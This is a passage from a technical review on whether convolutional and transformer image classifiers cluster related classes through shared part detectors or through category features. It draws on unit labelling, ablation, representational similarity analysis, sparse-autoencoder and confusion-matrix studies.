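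Fong and Vedaldi give a more systematic list, from an ImageNet-trained AlexNet. Of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer, 13 had an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept, and five of those responded to several mammals. One scored 0.21 for both horses and sheep and 0.20 for cows, and Fong and Vedaldi think it detects the torso of a farm animal. If they are right, *Network Dissection* might label it a "sheep" detector even though it detects a part that three classes share, so an object label doesn't rule out a part detector.

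Most of the other filters on the list combined concepts that look alike. One responded to washing machines and tunnels, and another to swimming pools, pool tables and aquariums. A third responded to bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley patterns, which all contain circles or swirls. None combined an animal with a vehicle. But the threshold of 0.15 is high, so a filter that responded strongly to one group and more weakly to another would not appear on the list.

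*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) gives an example of such a combination, a unit that responds to both cats and cars. It also describes a car detector built from window and wheel detectors, in which part detectors feed a category feature.

Retraining is another reason to be cautious about the names of units. Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on scenes and found that the labels of 117 of its 256 units changed. For example, two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows. The old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 of the 117 cases and a similar texture in 31, but they were similar kinds of object in only 13. A unit's label may therefore depend on which objects are in the training pictures, while the unit itself detects a more general shape or texture.

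### How many classes share an important filter?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also counted the important filters across all classes. Selecting nine filters for each of the 16 classes gave 144 selections, which included 105 different filters. Each of these filters was therefore important for about 1.4 classes on average, and at least 66 of them must have been important for only one. They conclude that classes share few filters and that each class relies on a few specialised ones.

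But the average doesn't show which classes share the filters. The table compares the observed number with the numbers that different arrangements would give, assuming exactly nine important filters per class.

| Arrangement | Different filters |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 144 |
| Nine filters chosen at random for each class | about 112 |
| Observed | 105 |
| Six vehicles share four filters, five mammals share five | 104 |
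| Six vehicles share all nine, and so do five mammals | 63 |

Random choice would give 256 × (1 − (1 − 9/256)¹⁶). The observed number is only slightly lower, so the total amount of sharing is close to what chance would produce. But the same total could also arise if every vehicle depends on four filters that all vehicles share, and every mammal on five that all mammals share. Random sharing would count against the parts explanation, while sharing within these groups would strongly support it. The total rules out only the extreme cases, in which related classes share all their important filters or no classes share any. A count for each pair of classes would distinguish random sharing from sharing within groups, but Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues don't give one.

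Some sharing is unavoidable in a network with many more classes than filters. If each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes depended on nine filters in a layer of 256, each filter would have to serve about 35 classes on average. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of their VGG-16 by importance for each of 365 scene classes. Units among the top four for many classes matched nameable concepts better than units that were important to one class or none. In this network, though, most of the nameable concepts were whole objects rather than parts.

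Counting important filters can also miss sharing, because a filter can be active for several classes but important to only a few. The effect of removing a filter on a class's score depends on both the filter's activation and the weights that connect it to that class. Suppose a wheel filter has an activation of 2 for both cars and buses, with a weight of 1 for "car" and 0.2 for "bus". Removing it lowers the car score by 2 but the bus score by only 0.4. The filter still makes the two classes similar in its own layer, because similarity there depends on activations.

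The measure may also be biased against filters that related classes share. In the earlier example, removing the shared leg unit lowered the probability of "horse" much less than removing the horse's own unit did, because the cow score fell as well. The average score of 69.2 looks like a probability in percent. If Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used probabilities, shared filters would have been more likely to fall below the threshold for importance.

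Sayyed and Restuccia (2025) counted shared activity instead, as part of *SINF*, a method for running only part of a network on each picture. They tagged each filter of a VGG-16 with the 20 classes that activated it most. To compare two classes, they divided the number of filters tagged with both by the number tagged with at least one. If 100 filters have the tag "dolphin", 100 have the tag "whale" and 50 have both, the result is 50/150, or 33%.

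In CIFAR-100, the dolphin class shared more filters with the whale class than with the table class. If each filter were tagged with 20 of the 100 classes at random, two classes would still share about 11% of their filters.

Dolphins and whales both have fins and smooth skin, have similar outlines and appear in photographs of the sea. Tables share none of these features, so comparing them with dolphins and whales doesn't show which features the shared filters detect. It would be more useful to compare dolphins with classes that share only some of the features, such as sharks, seals and ships.

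Sayyed and Restuccia also found that sharing weakens deeper in the network. In a ResNet-50, the difference between the average activations for otters and seals was 0.028 in the 40th convolutional layer and 0.111 in the 49th. Part of this increase may reflect different general levels of activation in the two layers. Still, a study that examines only the last layer could underestimate how many detectors related classes share in earlier layers.

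### Part features in newer models

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for part detectors in vision transformers such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), tests whether the autoencoders' features correspond to human-labelled attributes, including the colours and patterns of birds' body parts.

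They treat each feature as either on or off for a picture and compare it with the labels. Their score is F1, which combines precision (the fraction of pictures with the feature on that have the attribute) and recall (the fraction of pictures with the attribute that have the feature on):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An autoencoder may split an attribute such as "striped belly" across several features, perhaps one for stripes and another for the belly. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a small set of features for each attribute. They choose the feature that matches best, set aside the pictures it covers, and repeat with the remaining pictures until the score stops improving. These sets consistently matched the attributes better than single features did, so counting single features would underestimate how well the autoencoders represent parts, just as counting single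 filters did for AlexNet.

A match can still be accidental. If birds with striped bellies usually sit on reeds, a feature that detects reeds will match the label for striped bellies. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues generated pairs of pictures that differ in only one attribute, such as a plain belly and a striped one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. Larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so some of their extra matches were probably accidental. Klotz and colleagues also found that the other measures they compared could not reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from ones with random weights, which is a reason for caution about claims that rest on those measures alone.

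Their test comes closer to showing cause and effect than counting matching labels does, but it doesn't establish that these models have part detectors. Changing the pattern on a bird's belly shows whether a feature responds to stripes there, but not whether any feature responds to bellies, because the belly is present in both pictures. A test on birds alone also can't show whether dogs and horses share a feature for legs.

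No one seems to have done an equivalent of the count of 105 parts for the vision models of 2025 and 2026, or measured how many part features related classes share in them. PASCAL-Part would still be suitable for both. With an autoencoder trained on the image patches of DINOv2, researchers could check whether a feature is active on the legs of horses, cows and dogs, but inactive on the rest of each animal and on car wheels.

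## Do parts or categories better account for the similarity structure?

One way to study how much part detectors contribute to class clusters is to examine a whole layer without identifying any detectors. The labels of single units and the counts of important filters don't measure that contribution. If shared parts produce the clusters, a list of which objects have which parts should predict the layer's similarity matrix, but a list of categories should predict it better if the clusters come from features for whole categories.

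### Comparing matrices

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) is the standard way to make this comparison. Researchers run a set of pictures through a network and build a matrix of how much one layer's activations differ between each pair of pictures. They build a second matrix of the differences predicted by a hypothesis, such as differences in which parts are visible, and correlate the two. A set of 92 pictures gives 4,186 pairs. Many studies use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs, because a difference of two parts need not correspond to any fixed difference in activation.

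A list of part labels gives a matrix of squared distances between pictures. Each label is 1 if it applies to a picture and 0 if it doesn't, so the squared distance between two pictures is the number of labels that apply to only one of them. For the horse, cow, car and bus from the earlier example, the part labels "leg", "torso", "wheel" and "window" give a distance of 0 within each pair and 4 across pairs. The category labels "animal" and "vehicle" give 0 and 2. The two matrices correlate perfectly, so they will predict any network's matrix equally well.

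### Overlapping predictions

The overlap is less extreme in larger sets of classes, but it doesn't disappear. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) cites earlier work by Deselaers and Ferrari, who found that visual and semantic similarity correlate positively on ImageNet. Part lists and category lists probably correlate too, since most mammals have legs and most vehicles don't.

The overlap limits what a correlation with the network can show. Let p be the correlation between the part matrix and the network's matrix, c the correlation between the category matrix and the network's matrix, and r the correlation between the part and category matrices. Together, parts and categories explain this share of the variance in the network's matrix:

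R² = (p² + c² − 2pcr) / (1 − r²)

If p and c are both 0.6 and r is 0.8, parts and categories together explain 40% of the variance. Parts alone explain 0.6², or 36%, so including categories adds only 4 points. Including parts after categories also adds 4 points, and the remaining 32 points are common to both. The table shows how this split depends on the three correlations.

| Parts with network | Categories with network | Parts with categories | Explained together | Common to both | Parts only | Categories only |
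|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 40% | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 37% | 29 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 60% | 12 | 24 | 24 |

In the top row, most of the explained variance could come from parts, from categories, or from something that correlates with both, such as overall shape. The middle row shows that when the overlap is large, a small change in one correlation can make parts look several times as important as categories. When the overlap is small, as in the bottom row, each list explains a substantial share of the variance that the other cannot.

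Incomplete part labels can also make categories appear to explain unique variance when they explain none. Suppose the network's similarity matrix depends only on parts and would correlate at 0.75 with a perfect list of them. Categories correlate with the matrix only because they correlate at 0.8 with the true parts. If annotators miss some parts, so that their list also correlates at 0.8 with the true parts, the list and the categories will each correlate at 0.6 with the matrix and at 0.64 with each other. Categories will then appear to explain 8% of the variance on their own, even though they have no influence. Poor category labels could favour parts in the same way.

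In 2016, Jozwik and colleagues measured how the human inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that processes objects, responded to 96 pictures, and compared the responses with lists of features and categories. The two lists explained about the same amount, and they overlapped enough that combining them did not significantly improve the prediction. This result could come from a region that responds to categories or from one that responds to features useful for telling categories apart.

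A later study, *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* (Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2023), partly separated parts from categories by splitting the labels into smaller groups, such as parts, colours and basic-level categories. Each group's unique contribution was the variance explained by the full model minus the variance explained without that group. In higher visual areas, parts and basic-level categories each explained some variance that the other did not.

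The two brain studies used different recording methods and tested their results differently. In 2016, Jozwik and colleagues resampled the pictures to check whether a difference between models would hold for other pictures. In 2023, they tested whether the effects were consistent across 15 people. For a classifier, resampling the pictures or classes is the more relevant check, because a trained network normally gives the same activations for the same picture every time.

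### Parts and categories in AlexNet and VGG-16

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct comparison in image classifiers. The study used 92 colour pictures of objects on a plain grey background, so scenery can't explain the results. Fifteen people described each object's visible features and categories, and a second group checked which descriptions fitted which pictures. Merging descriptions that nearly always occurred together left 120 feature labels and 114 category labels. About two thirds of the feature labels were parts, such as "eye" and "handle", and most of the others were colours, textures and contours.

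The study is mainly about human judgments of similarity. Sixteen people arranged the pictures on a screen so that similar objects were close together, and most of the category models predicted these arrangements better than any layer of AlexNet or VGG-16 did. All but one of the participants reported arranging the pictures by category. Because this result is about people's judgments, it doesn't show that the networks represent categories.

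To study the networks themselves, Jozwik and colleagues correlated each layer's matrix with the matrices built from labels. In both networks, the convolutional layers generally matched features better than categories. The fully connected layers, which come at the end and have single neurons instead of maps, matched categories better. Parts matched the late convolutional layers best, while basic-level and more general categories matched the fully connected layers best, especially the last one.

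We would expect this pattern if part detectors feed into category features. It suggests that parts account for more of the similarity in the late convolutional layers, while categories account for more near the output. But the pattern may be misleading for several reasons.

Jozwik and colleagues weighted the units of each layer, and the labels, to predict human judgments as well as possible, so the matrices in this comparison differ from the networks' original ones. Suppose a layer contains a leg unit and an "animal" unit, and the leg unit is twice as active. The leg unit then accounts for four fifths of the squared distance between a horse and a car. If people judge similarity purely by category, the fitting could reduce the leg unit's weight to zero, and the layer would then match the category labels perfectly.

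All layers went through this fitting, so the fitting alone doesn't explain why they differ. But AlexNet's last convolutional layer has only 256 maps to weight, while the fully connected layers have many more units, which may have made the later layers easier to match to human categories.

Position is another difference between the layers. For a convolutional layer, Jozwik and colleagues compared the activation maps position by position. If a leg detector has an activation of 1 on the left of one picture and 1 on the right of another, the squared distance is 2. The distance is 1 between a picture with a leg and a picture without one. Two horses standing differently could therefore seem less alike than a horse and a car, even with a perfect leg detector, so the comparison may underestimate the role of parts in the convolutional layers. Comparing each unit's highest activation in each picture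 would avoid the problem.

The last layer also needs a separate interpretation, because it contains one score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Two pictures are similar there if the network gives high scores to the same labels for both. Training ties each score to one class, so similarity in this layer can match the category labels even if no earlier layer has a general "vehicle" or "mammal" feature.

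The pictures limit the result too. The set contained 24 faces, 12 human and 12 animal, which share the category "face" but also eyes, noses and mouths. The label "wheels" could not link any objects, because it applied only to an office chair in the 96 pictures for which people originally wrote the labels. It therefore added 1 to the distance between the office chair and each of the other 95 pictures, and nothing to the distance between any other pair. This makes the office chair less similar to everything else, but doesn't show whether wheels make vehicles similar.

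The 2023 study's version of the list was also uneven, with 82 labels for parts but only 15 for shape, 12 for texture and 10 for colour. Textures are hard to put into words, so a weak match between a layer and the texture labels could mean that the labels describe the textures badly. Measurements taken from the pictures themselves would be a fairer test of the rival explanation based on shape and texture.

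### Which layers produce the broad clusters

In AlexNet and VGG-16, general categories matched the last layers best. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features*, obtained a different result with ResNet-50. They recorded the brain activity of three people watching hours of natural videos and trained a linear model to predict it from ResNet-50's features. They then used the model to predict responses to 64,000 pictures from 80 categories. The predicted responses formed three clusters, which were biological objects, non-biological objects and scenes.

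To find out which features produced these clusters, Wen and colleagues repeated the prediction using one layer's features at a time, with all other layers' features set to zero. They measured how clearly the similarity matrix divided into the three groups and found the clearest division with layer 31, whose features are roughly midway between simple and abstract. Example features from this layer responded to shapes and patterns, heads and eyes, and parts of scenes such as houses.

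Within biological objects, the predicted responses divided further into land animals, aquatic animals, plants and humans. This division was clearest with the highest layer, whose more abstract features resembled whole objects. The broadest groups depended most on features of medium complexity. If they came from a "biological object" feature near the output, they should have depended more on the abstract features.

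These results favour visible features over category features as the source of the broadest clusters, but they don't separate parts from shapes, since layer 31 contains both. They are also indirect, because the linear model gives more weight to features that help predict human brain activity. The clusters in its predictions may therefore differ from those in ResNet-50's own activations.

### Classes whose parts and categories disagree

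Classes for which parts and category predict different similarities could help separate the two explanations. A dolphin is a mammal but is shaped like a fish. An office chair and a cart both have wheels but belong to different categories, while a sailing boat and a car are both vehicles but have few parts in common. More pictures of horses, cows, cars and buses would not help, because the animals share both parts and a category, and so do the vehicles.

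The next table compares four objects with simplified labels. The office chair has wheels and a backrest, the cart has wheels and a handle, the car has wheels and windows, and the sailing boat has a mast and a sail. The only category labels are "furniture" and "vehicle".

| Pair | Distance by parts | Distance by category |
|---|---|---|
| Office chair and cart | 2 | 2 |
| Office chair and car | 2 | 2 |
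| Office chair and sailing boat | 4 | 2 |
| Cart and car | 2 | 0 |
| Cart and sailing boat | 4 | 0 |
| Car and sailing boat | 4 | 0 |

The two columns have a correlation of −0.33, compared with 1 for the two animals and two vehicles. The office chair should be closer to the cart than the sailing boat is to the car if the clusters come from parts, and farther if they come from categories.

The sailing boat also has a different outline from a car and usually appears on water, so shape or background could explain a large distance between them, just as parts could. The office chair and the cart are a better test because their outlines and usual settings differ. If they were unusually close, wheels would be a plausible reason. But wheels are a small part of either object, so the effect could be too weak to detect in a single pair.

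*Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) provides some informal examples from ImageNet. It compares class similarities derived from a network's outputs with path lengths between the classes in WordNet. Both measures gave the Egyptian cat similar neighbours. For the soccer ball, however, one of the closest classes in the network was the football helmet, which is far away in WordNet. Mushrooms and red wine also had very different neighbours by the two measures. Categories alone can't explain the similarity between the ball and the helmet, but parts are not a good explanation either, since the most obvious things the two share are a round outline and a sports field setting.

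#### Separating shape from category

Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) tested this systematically for shape in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, using two sets of pictures. One had 32 grey pictures, including a guinea pig, a squash, a slug and a wooden spoon. Half showed animals and half showed other things, with compact and elongated shapes in both halves. The other set had 54 pictures from six categories, such as animals, tools and musical instruments, with nine types of shape spread across the categories. People arranged the pictures once by shape and once by meaning, which gave the two matrices for the comparison.

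The correlation between the shape and category matrices was only 0.006 in the larger set. In the smaller set it was 0.48, so Zeman and colleagues used partial correlations, which remove the influence of one matrix before measuring that of the other. They tested VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a version of AlexNet, all trained on ImageNet. The table gives the range of final-layer correlations across the four networks.

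| | Shape | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pictures | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| 54 pictures | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.37 |

The correlation with category was at or below chance through most layers, rose in the last few and peaked in the final one. The correlation with shape was already present in the first layer in most cases and remained at the end. The shape and category matrices for the larger set are almost independent, so their squared correlations can be added. Shape explains about 10% to 13% of the variance in the order of the pairs, and category explains about 6% to 14%, with almost no overlap. Shape alone therefore can't account for the similarity of related objects in these networks.

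However, Zeman and colleagues separated category from shape but not from parts, so their results don't show that the networks have category features. A slug may be as long and thin as a wooden spoon, but it has a head, and a guinea pig has eyes and ears that a squash lacks. The parts explanation therefore predicts, as the category explanation does, that networks will represent animals of different shapes similarly. Sports equipment would be more informative, since a ball and a racket have few parts in common. If a network also grouped these objects together, neither shape nor parts would be a likely reason.

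#### Objects that look like animals

Toys and household objects shaped like animals are another useful case. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, used 33 of these lookalikes, 33 animals and 33 ordinary objects. Many lookalikes, such as a cuddly toy, have a head, legs or other animal parts. If the clusters depended mainly on shared parts, the lookalikes should be close to real animals.

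In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the lookalikes were closer to ordinary objects than to animals. On a scale where the average distance between all pictures is 1, they were 0.77 from the objects and 1.18 from the animals. The final layer's matrix correlated at 0.60 with a matrix that groups the lookalikes with objects, but only at 0.07 with one that groups them with animals. The layer before it showed the same pattern more weakly, and a VGG network gave similar results. By contrast, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) found in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex* that human visual cortex's early responses to lookalikes were very similar to its responses to animals.

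This is evidence against the parts explanation, at least for the last layers. Duyck and colleagues also tested a network trained to rely more on shape than texture, and it did not group the lookalikes with animals either. That is some evidence against the alternative explanation that networks separate the lookalikes by texture, since a ceramic cow has the surface of a cup. ImageNet's labels may have contributed to the result. The classes include the teddy bear and the piggy bank, so training rewards a network for separating at least some lookalikes from the animals they resemble.

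Duyck and colleagues reversed the pattern by retraining only the last two layers of AlexNet to classify lookalikes as animals. On new pictures, the distance from lookalikes to animals fell to 0.53 and the distance to objects rose to 1.47. The earlier layers may detect heads, eyes or outlines that lookalikes share with animals, and the retrained layers may have given these features more weight. Alternatively, the network may have learned to recognise lookalikes separately and assign them the same label as animals. Measuring the distances in the late convolutional layers, where parts matched best in the 2017 study, would help to decide between these explanations.

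#### Unexpected members of a cluster

A cluster can also contain members that don't belong to its category, and these may show what the cluster's members have in common. Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*, used this approach with recordings from 94 neurons in two monkeys that were shown 213 pictures. They grouped the pictures by the neurons' responses, then compared each group with lists of objects similar in meaning, shape or simple properties such as brightness.

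The cluster that contained faces, for example, also contained other round things, including a cup and a ball, so it matched "round objects" better than "faces". More than half of the clusters that matched a category matched a list of visually similar objects more closely. The clearest exception was the cluster of four-limbed animals, which none of the measures of visual similarity explained. Yet this cluster also contained cars and grand pianos. Baldassi and colleagues suspect that its members share a visual property that is hard to measure. It could be a large body resting on several supports, which would resemble the pose features in GoogLeNet that respond to both mammals and vehicles.

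Baldassi and colleagues' image set included at least two similar pictures of most objects, such as two hats or two horses. In one of their analyses, six of eleven semantic categories matched a cluster significantly when they treated every picture as independent, but only the four-limbed animals did when they counted similar pictures of the same object as one. ImageNet's many dog breeds could inflate significance in the same way. A matrix of all 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, but these provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence.

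### What a test on newer models would need

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares interpretable dimensions in a network's representations with those behind human similarity judgments. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network's were mostly visual. This makes it less likely that abstract category features dominate a network's similarity structure. But a visual dimension could represent a part, a shape, a colour or a texture, so the finding doesn't indicate whether most shared features are parts.

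PartImageNet, a collection of ImageNet pictures with outlined parts, would suit a direct comparison of parts and categories, but no one seems to have used it for this. Researchers could build the part matrix from how often each part is visible in each class, so that wheels would count for buses only as often as the photographs show them. The result would also depend on how the parts are labeled. Separate labels for a bird's head and a dog's head would make the part matrix reproduce the categories, while a single "head" label would build in a similarity that the network may not detect.

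Researchers must also choose a source for the category matrix. WordNet is the usual one, but Bersch and colleagues compared their classifiers with similarities that CLIP's text encoder computes from phrases of the form "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Language-based similarities may follow everyday categories better than WordNet does, but they probably also contain information about parts, because people who write about cars also write about wheels.

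Bersch and colleagues found that broad groups of related classes recur across supervised classifiers, but the exact order of a class's nearest neighbours varies. A difference in how well parts and categories account for similarity could therefore be specific to one network if it depends on this order. Testing several networks would show whether the difference is general.

Generated pictures could remove some of the remaining overlap with texture and simple shape. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) tested people with visual anagrams, single images that look like an animal in one orientation and an inanimate object in another. Turning the image leaves nearly all its low-level features the same, so these features could not easily explain why a network's activations moved from the animal cluster to the object cluster, if they did. Parts still could, because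 a person who sees a dog in the image also sees its head and legs, and a network might detect them too.

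## Does removing shared units change which classes are confused?

If related classes share part detectors, the sharing should affect a classifier's mistakes as well as its similarity matrix. Researchers can examine the mistakes of an intact network, or remove units and see how the mistakes change. Only removing units can show that a unit causes a confusion.

### What the errors of an intact classifier show

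The link between confusion and WordNet is older than deep image classifiers. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, arranged 7,404 ImageNet classes in WordNet order and computed a classifier's confusion matrix. The errors formed two large blocks, roughly animals and artefacts, with smaller blocks inside them. Alsallakh and colleagues later found similar blocks in convolutional networks. Faint stripes across the 2010 matrix showed that some confusions did not follow WordNet.

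Deng and colleagues also tested whether WordNet predicts how hard a set of classes is to tell apart. They defined the distance between two classes as the height of the lowest category that contains both, where height is the number of steps on the longest path down to a class. The distance between a sailboat and any aircraft is 6 because the lowest category that contains both, "craft", has a height of 6. Accuracy was lower on sets of classes with a smaller average distance. It was more than three times as high on 200 random classes as on 134 kinds of fungus. The sets ranked in the same order under four classification methods.

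None of the four systems was a neural network. The most accurate one counted how often each of 1,000 standard patterns appeared in small patches of the picture, and a separately trained classifier for each class then scored the counts. This system had no learned part detectors and no features for whole categories, yet its errors still formed blocks. That gives some support to the view that similar local shapes and textures are enough to produce them. But the system classified only 6.4% of pictures correctly when choosing among all 10,184 categories, and the few errors of a good network may have other causes.

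In *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, Kang and Lin (2021) worked in the opposite direction and built a hierarchy from the errors alone. The table gives invented results for 100 pictures of each of four classes.

| True class | Labelled horse | Labelled cow | Labelled car | Labelled bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 90 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow | 12 | 86 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 94 | 5 |
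| Bus | 1 | 0 | 9 | 90 |

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Divide each row by its total, so that the entries become error rates.
2. Average the two error rates for each pair of classes to get their similarity. It is (0.08 + 0.12)/2 = 0.10 for horse and cow, 0.07 for car and bus, 0 for cow and car, and 0.01 for the other three pairs.
3. Merge two classes if their similarity is above zero and, after adding a small tolerance, at least as high as either class's similarity to any other class. The tolerance is a fraction r of the highest similarity in the table. With r = 0.1, it is 0.01. Horse and cow merge because 0.11 is more than 0.10, and car and bus merge because 0.08 is more than 0.07. Horse and bus stay apart because 0.02 is less than 0.10.
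4. Average the similarities between members of the new groups, and repeat from step 3. The similarity between the animals and the vehicles is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/4 = 0.0075. No other pair remains, so the two groups merge at the top of the tree.

Kang and Lin applied this to two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 93.6% and 97.6%. Both resulting trees matched the WordNet tree for eight of the ten classes. The exceptions were birds and frogs, which the less accurate network confused often enough for the algorithm to merge them. The agreement is encouraging, but a test with ten classes is not demanding. The more accurate network also made only about 240 errors on the 10,000 test pictures, spread over 90 possible confusions, so a few pictures could change the finer branches.

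A tree like this fits all three explanations for class clusters equally well. In the earlier example with leg, torso, wheel and window units, fur and outline units with the same activations could replace the leg and torso units. So could a single "mammal" unit whose activation and readout weight are both 1.41. Either replacement would give the same scores, and therefore the same errors and the same tree.

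Some confusions come from the labels rather than the network's features. Deng and colleagues note that "shorebird", "bird" and "animal" are all correct labels for a redshank, and that a picture labelled "sailboat" may show a trimaran. When a list contains both general and specific names, many "errors" between related classes are therefore correct answers. Correct answers can also be counted as errors when a picture shows several objects. If a street photograph labelled "car" also shows a bus, the answer "bus" is counted as a mistake between two vehicles. A photograph of a horse pulling a cart can similarly produce a mistake between an animal and a vehicle. Guo's finding that 30% of ImageNet's validation pictures show several labelled objects suggests that such cases are common.

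### Removing units from scene and object classifiers

Bau and colleagues used their VGG-16, which sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. Without retraining it, they set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn and ranked the units by how much this hurt recognition of a given scene in the training pictures. They then removed the top-ranked units together and tested the network on new pictures. They measured how accurately the network told one scene from all the others, where guessing gives 50%.

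Bau and colleagues found that the four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%. Removing each scene's top 20 units gave similar results for the other scenes, with an average accuracy of 53.0%.

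Removing the 20 ski resort units lowered accuracy over all 365 scene classes from 53.3% to 52.6%. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so misclassifying every ski resort image would lower accuracy by only 0.27 points. The rest of the 0.7-point drop must come from other scenes that use the same units.

The test cannot show whether ski resort pictures were mislabelled as snowy mountains or as kitchens, because it treats the other 364 scenes as a single class. Bau and colleagues know the wrong label only in a separate experiment, where they imperceptibly changed the pixels of a ski resort picture until the network gave it the label they had chosen, "bedroom". The change weakened the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened units for beds, heads and sofas. Ablation can only weaken units, so a picture that loses its correct label gets whichever wrong label has the highest remaining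 score.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units and measured the loss in accuracy for every class. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for "waterfall" and also reduced it for "fountain" and "hot spring".

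One unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet detects wheels, and the three classes that suffered most from its removal all have wheels as an important part. This is direct evidence that several classes depend on the same part detector. Another unit in the same network responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it hurt the classification of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles most. So some units serve both related and unrelated classes, and the feature those classes share need not be a part.

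With hundreds of classes, removing any unit will lower accuracy on at least one of them by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random mixtures of units, which lowered accuracy on the most affected class less than removing individual units did. They then removed several units in sequence, choosing at each step the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given scene. Removing five such units lowered accuracy on the scene by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units had almost no effect.

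Neither study recorded which wrong labels the network gave after units were removed. The lists of worst-hit classes show which classes depend on a unit, but the shared-parts explanation also predicts which classes they will be mistaken for. Zhou and colleagues tested 200 pictures per scene, so the 23-point drop means that the network misclassified about 46 more youth hostel pictures. If it labelled these as bedrooms, the bed unit was separating two related scenes. If it labelled them as offices, the unit was separating rooms with beds from other rooms, as the derivation predicts for a shared detector. The published figures are consistent with either result. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, who removed filters from an object classifier, likewise measured only the score of the correct class.

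Removing related units together comes closer to testing whether shared units affect which classes are confused. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed 27 units that matched six clothing concepts, such as "shirt" and "trouser", from an AlexNet trained on scenes. The share of images with the correct scene among the network's top five answers fell by 8 points for clothing stores, 6 for gift shops and 5 for dressing rooms. Removing only the units for "jersey" did less damage and affected scenes less closely related to clothing, including castles, but it also removed fewer units.

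The top-five measure gives weak evidence about which scenes the network confuses after the ablation. If "clothing store" and "dressing room" only swap places within the top five, a picture of a clothing store still counts as correct. It counts as an error only when at least five other scenes score higher. Few scenes involve clothes, so some of those five were probably unrelated. But the network may have ranked unrelated scenes that high before the ablation too.

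### Suppressing features in a newer classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tests a more recent design, the 2022 convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny. He trained it to recognise 70 aircraft families, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. He then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last feature layer and chose eight features that seemed to respond to structures such as landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. For each feature, he used the 50 image patches that activated it most.

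Sharma measured the score of the correct class and the margin, which is

margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

Setting a feature to zero everywhere in the picture lowered the correct class's score by 0.098 and the margin by 0.113 on average, and never changed the predicted class. Removing random features had almost no effect. Blurring the picture around the patch lowered the correct class's score by 4.5 and changed the prediction in 22.0% of cases, while blurring random regions of the same size changed it in 4.5%.

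The features differ in a way that matters for the parts explanation but doesn't show in the average. If the correct class and its closest rival share a feature, suppressing it should lower both scores and leave the margin between them nearly unchanged. The last column of the table below, which Sharma does not report, is the drop in the margin minus the drop in the correct class's score.

| Feature responds mainly to | Top patches from one family | Drop in correct score | Drop in margin | Change in best wrong score |
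|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings | 36% | 0.012 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 78% | 0.081 | 0.033 | −0.048 |
| Windows of airliners | 78% | 0.074 | 0.016 | −0.058 |
| Windows of business jets | 90% | 0.038 | 0.043 | +0.005 |
| Struts of biplanes | 98% | 0.121 | 0.186 | +0.065 |
| Landing gear of the Boeing 737 | 100% | 0.073 | 0.114 | +0.041 |
| Landing gear of the Dash 8 | 100% | 0.151 | 0.160 | +0.009 |
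| Wing and engines of the Boeing 747 | 100% | 0.237 | 0.352 | +0.115 |

Removing the three features that respond to the widest range of aircraft lowers the highest score among the wrong classes along with the correct class's score. Removing features that respond almost entirely to one family has the opposite effect. The derivation predicts this pattern for shared and unshared detectors.

This evidence is only suggestive, however. The experiment uses eight hand-picked features, the effects are tiny, and Sharma doesn't name the rival class, which may change when the feature is missing. Most of the features respond to neighbouring structures as well as the named part. Because every class is an aircraft, the experiment can't show errors moving from vehicles to animals.

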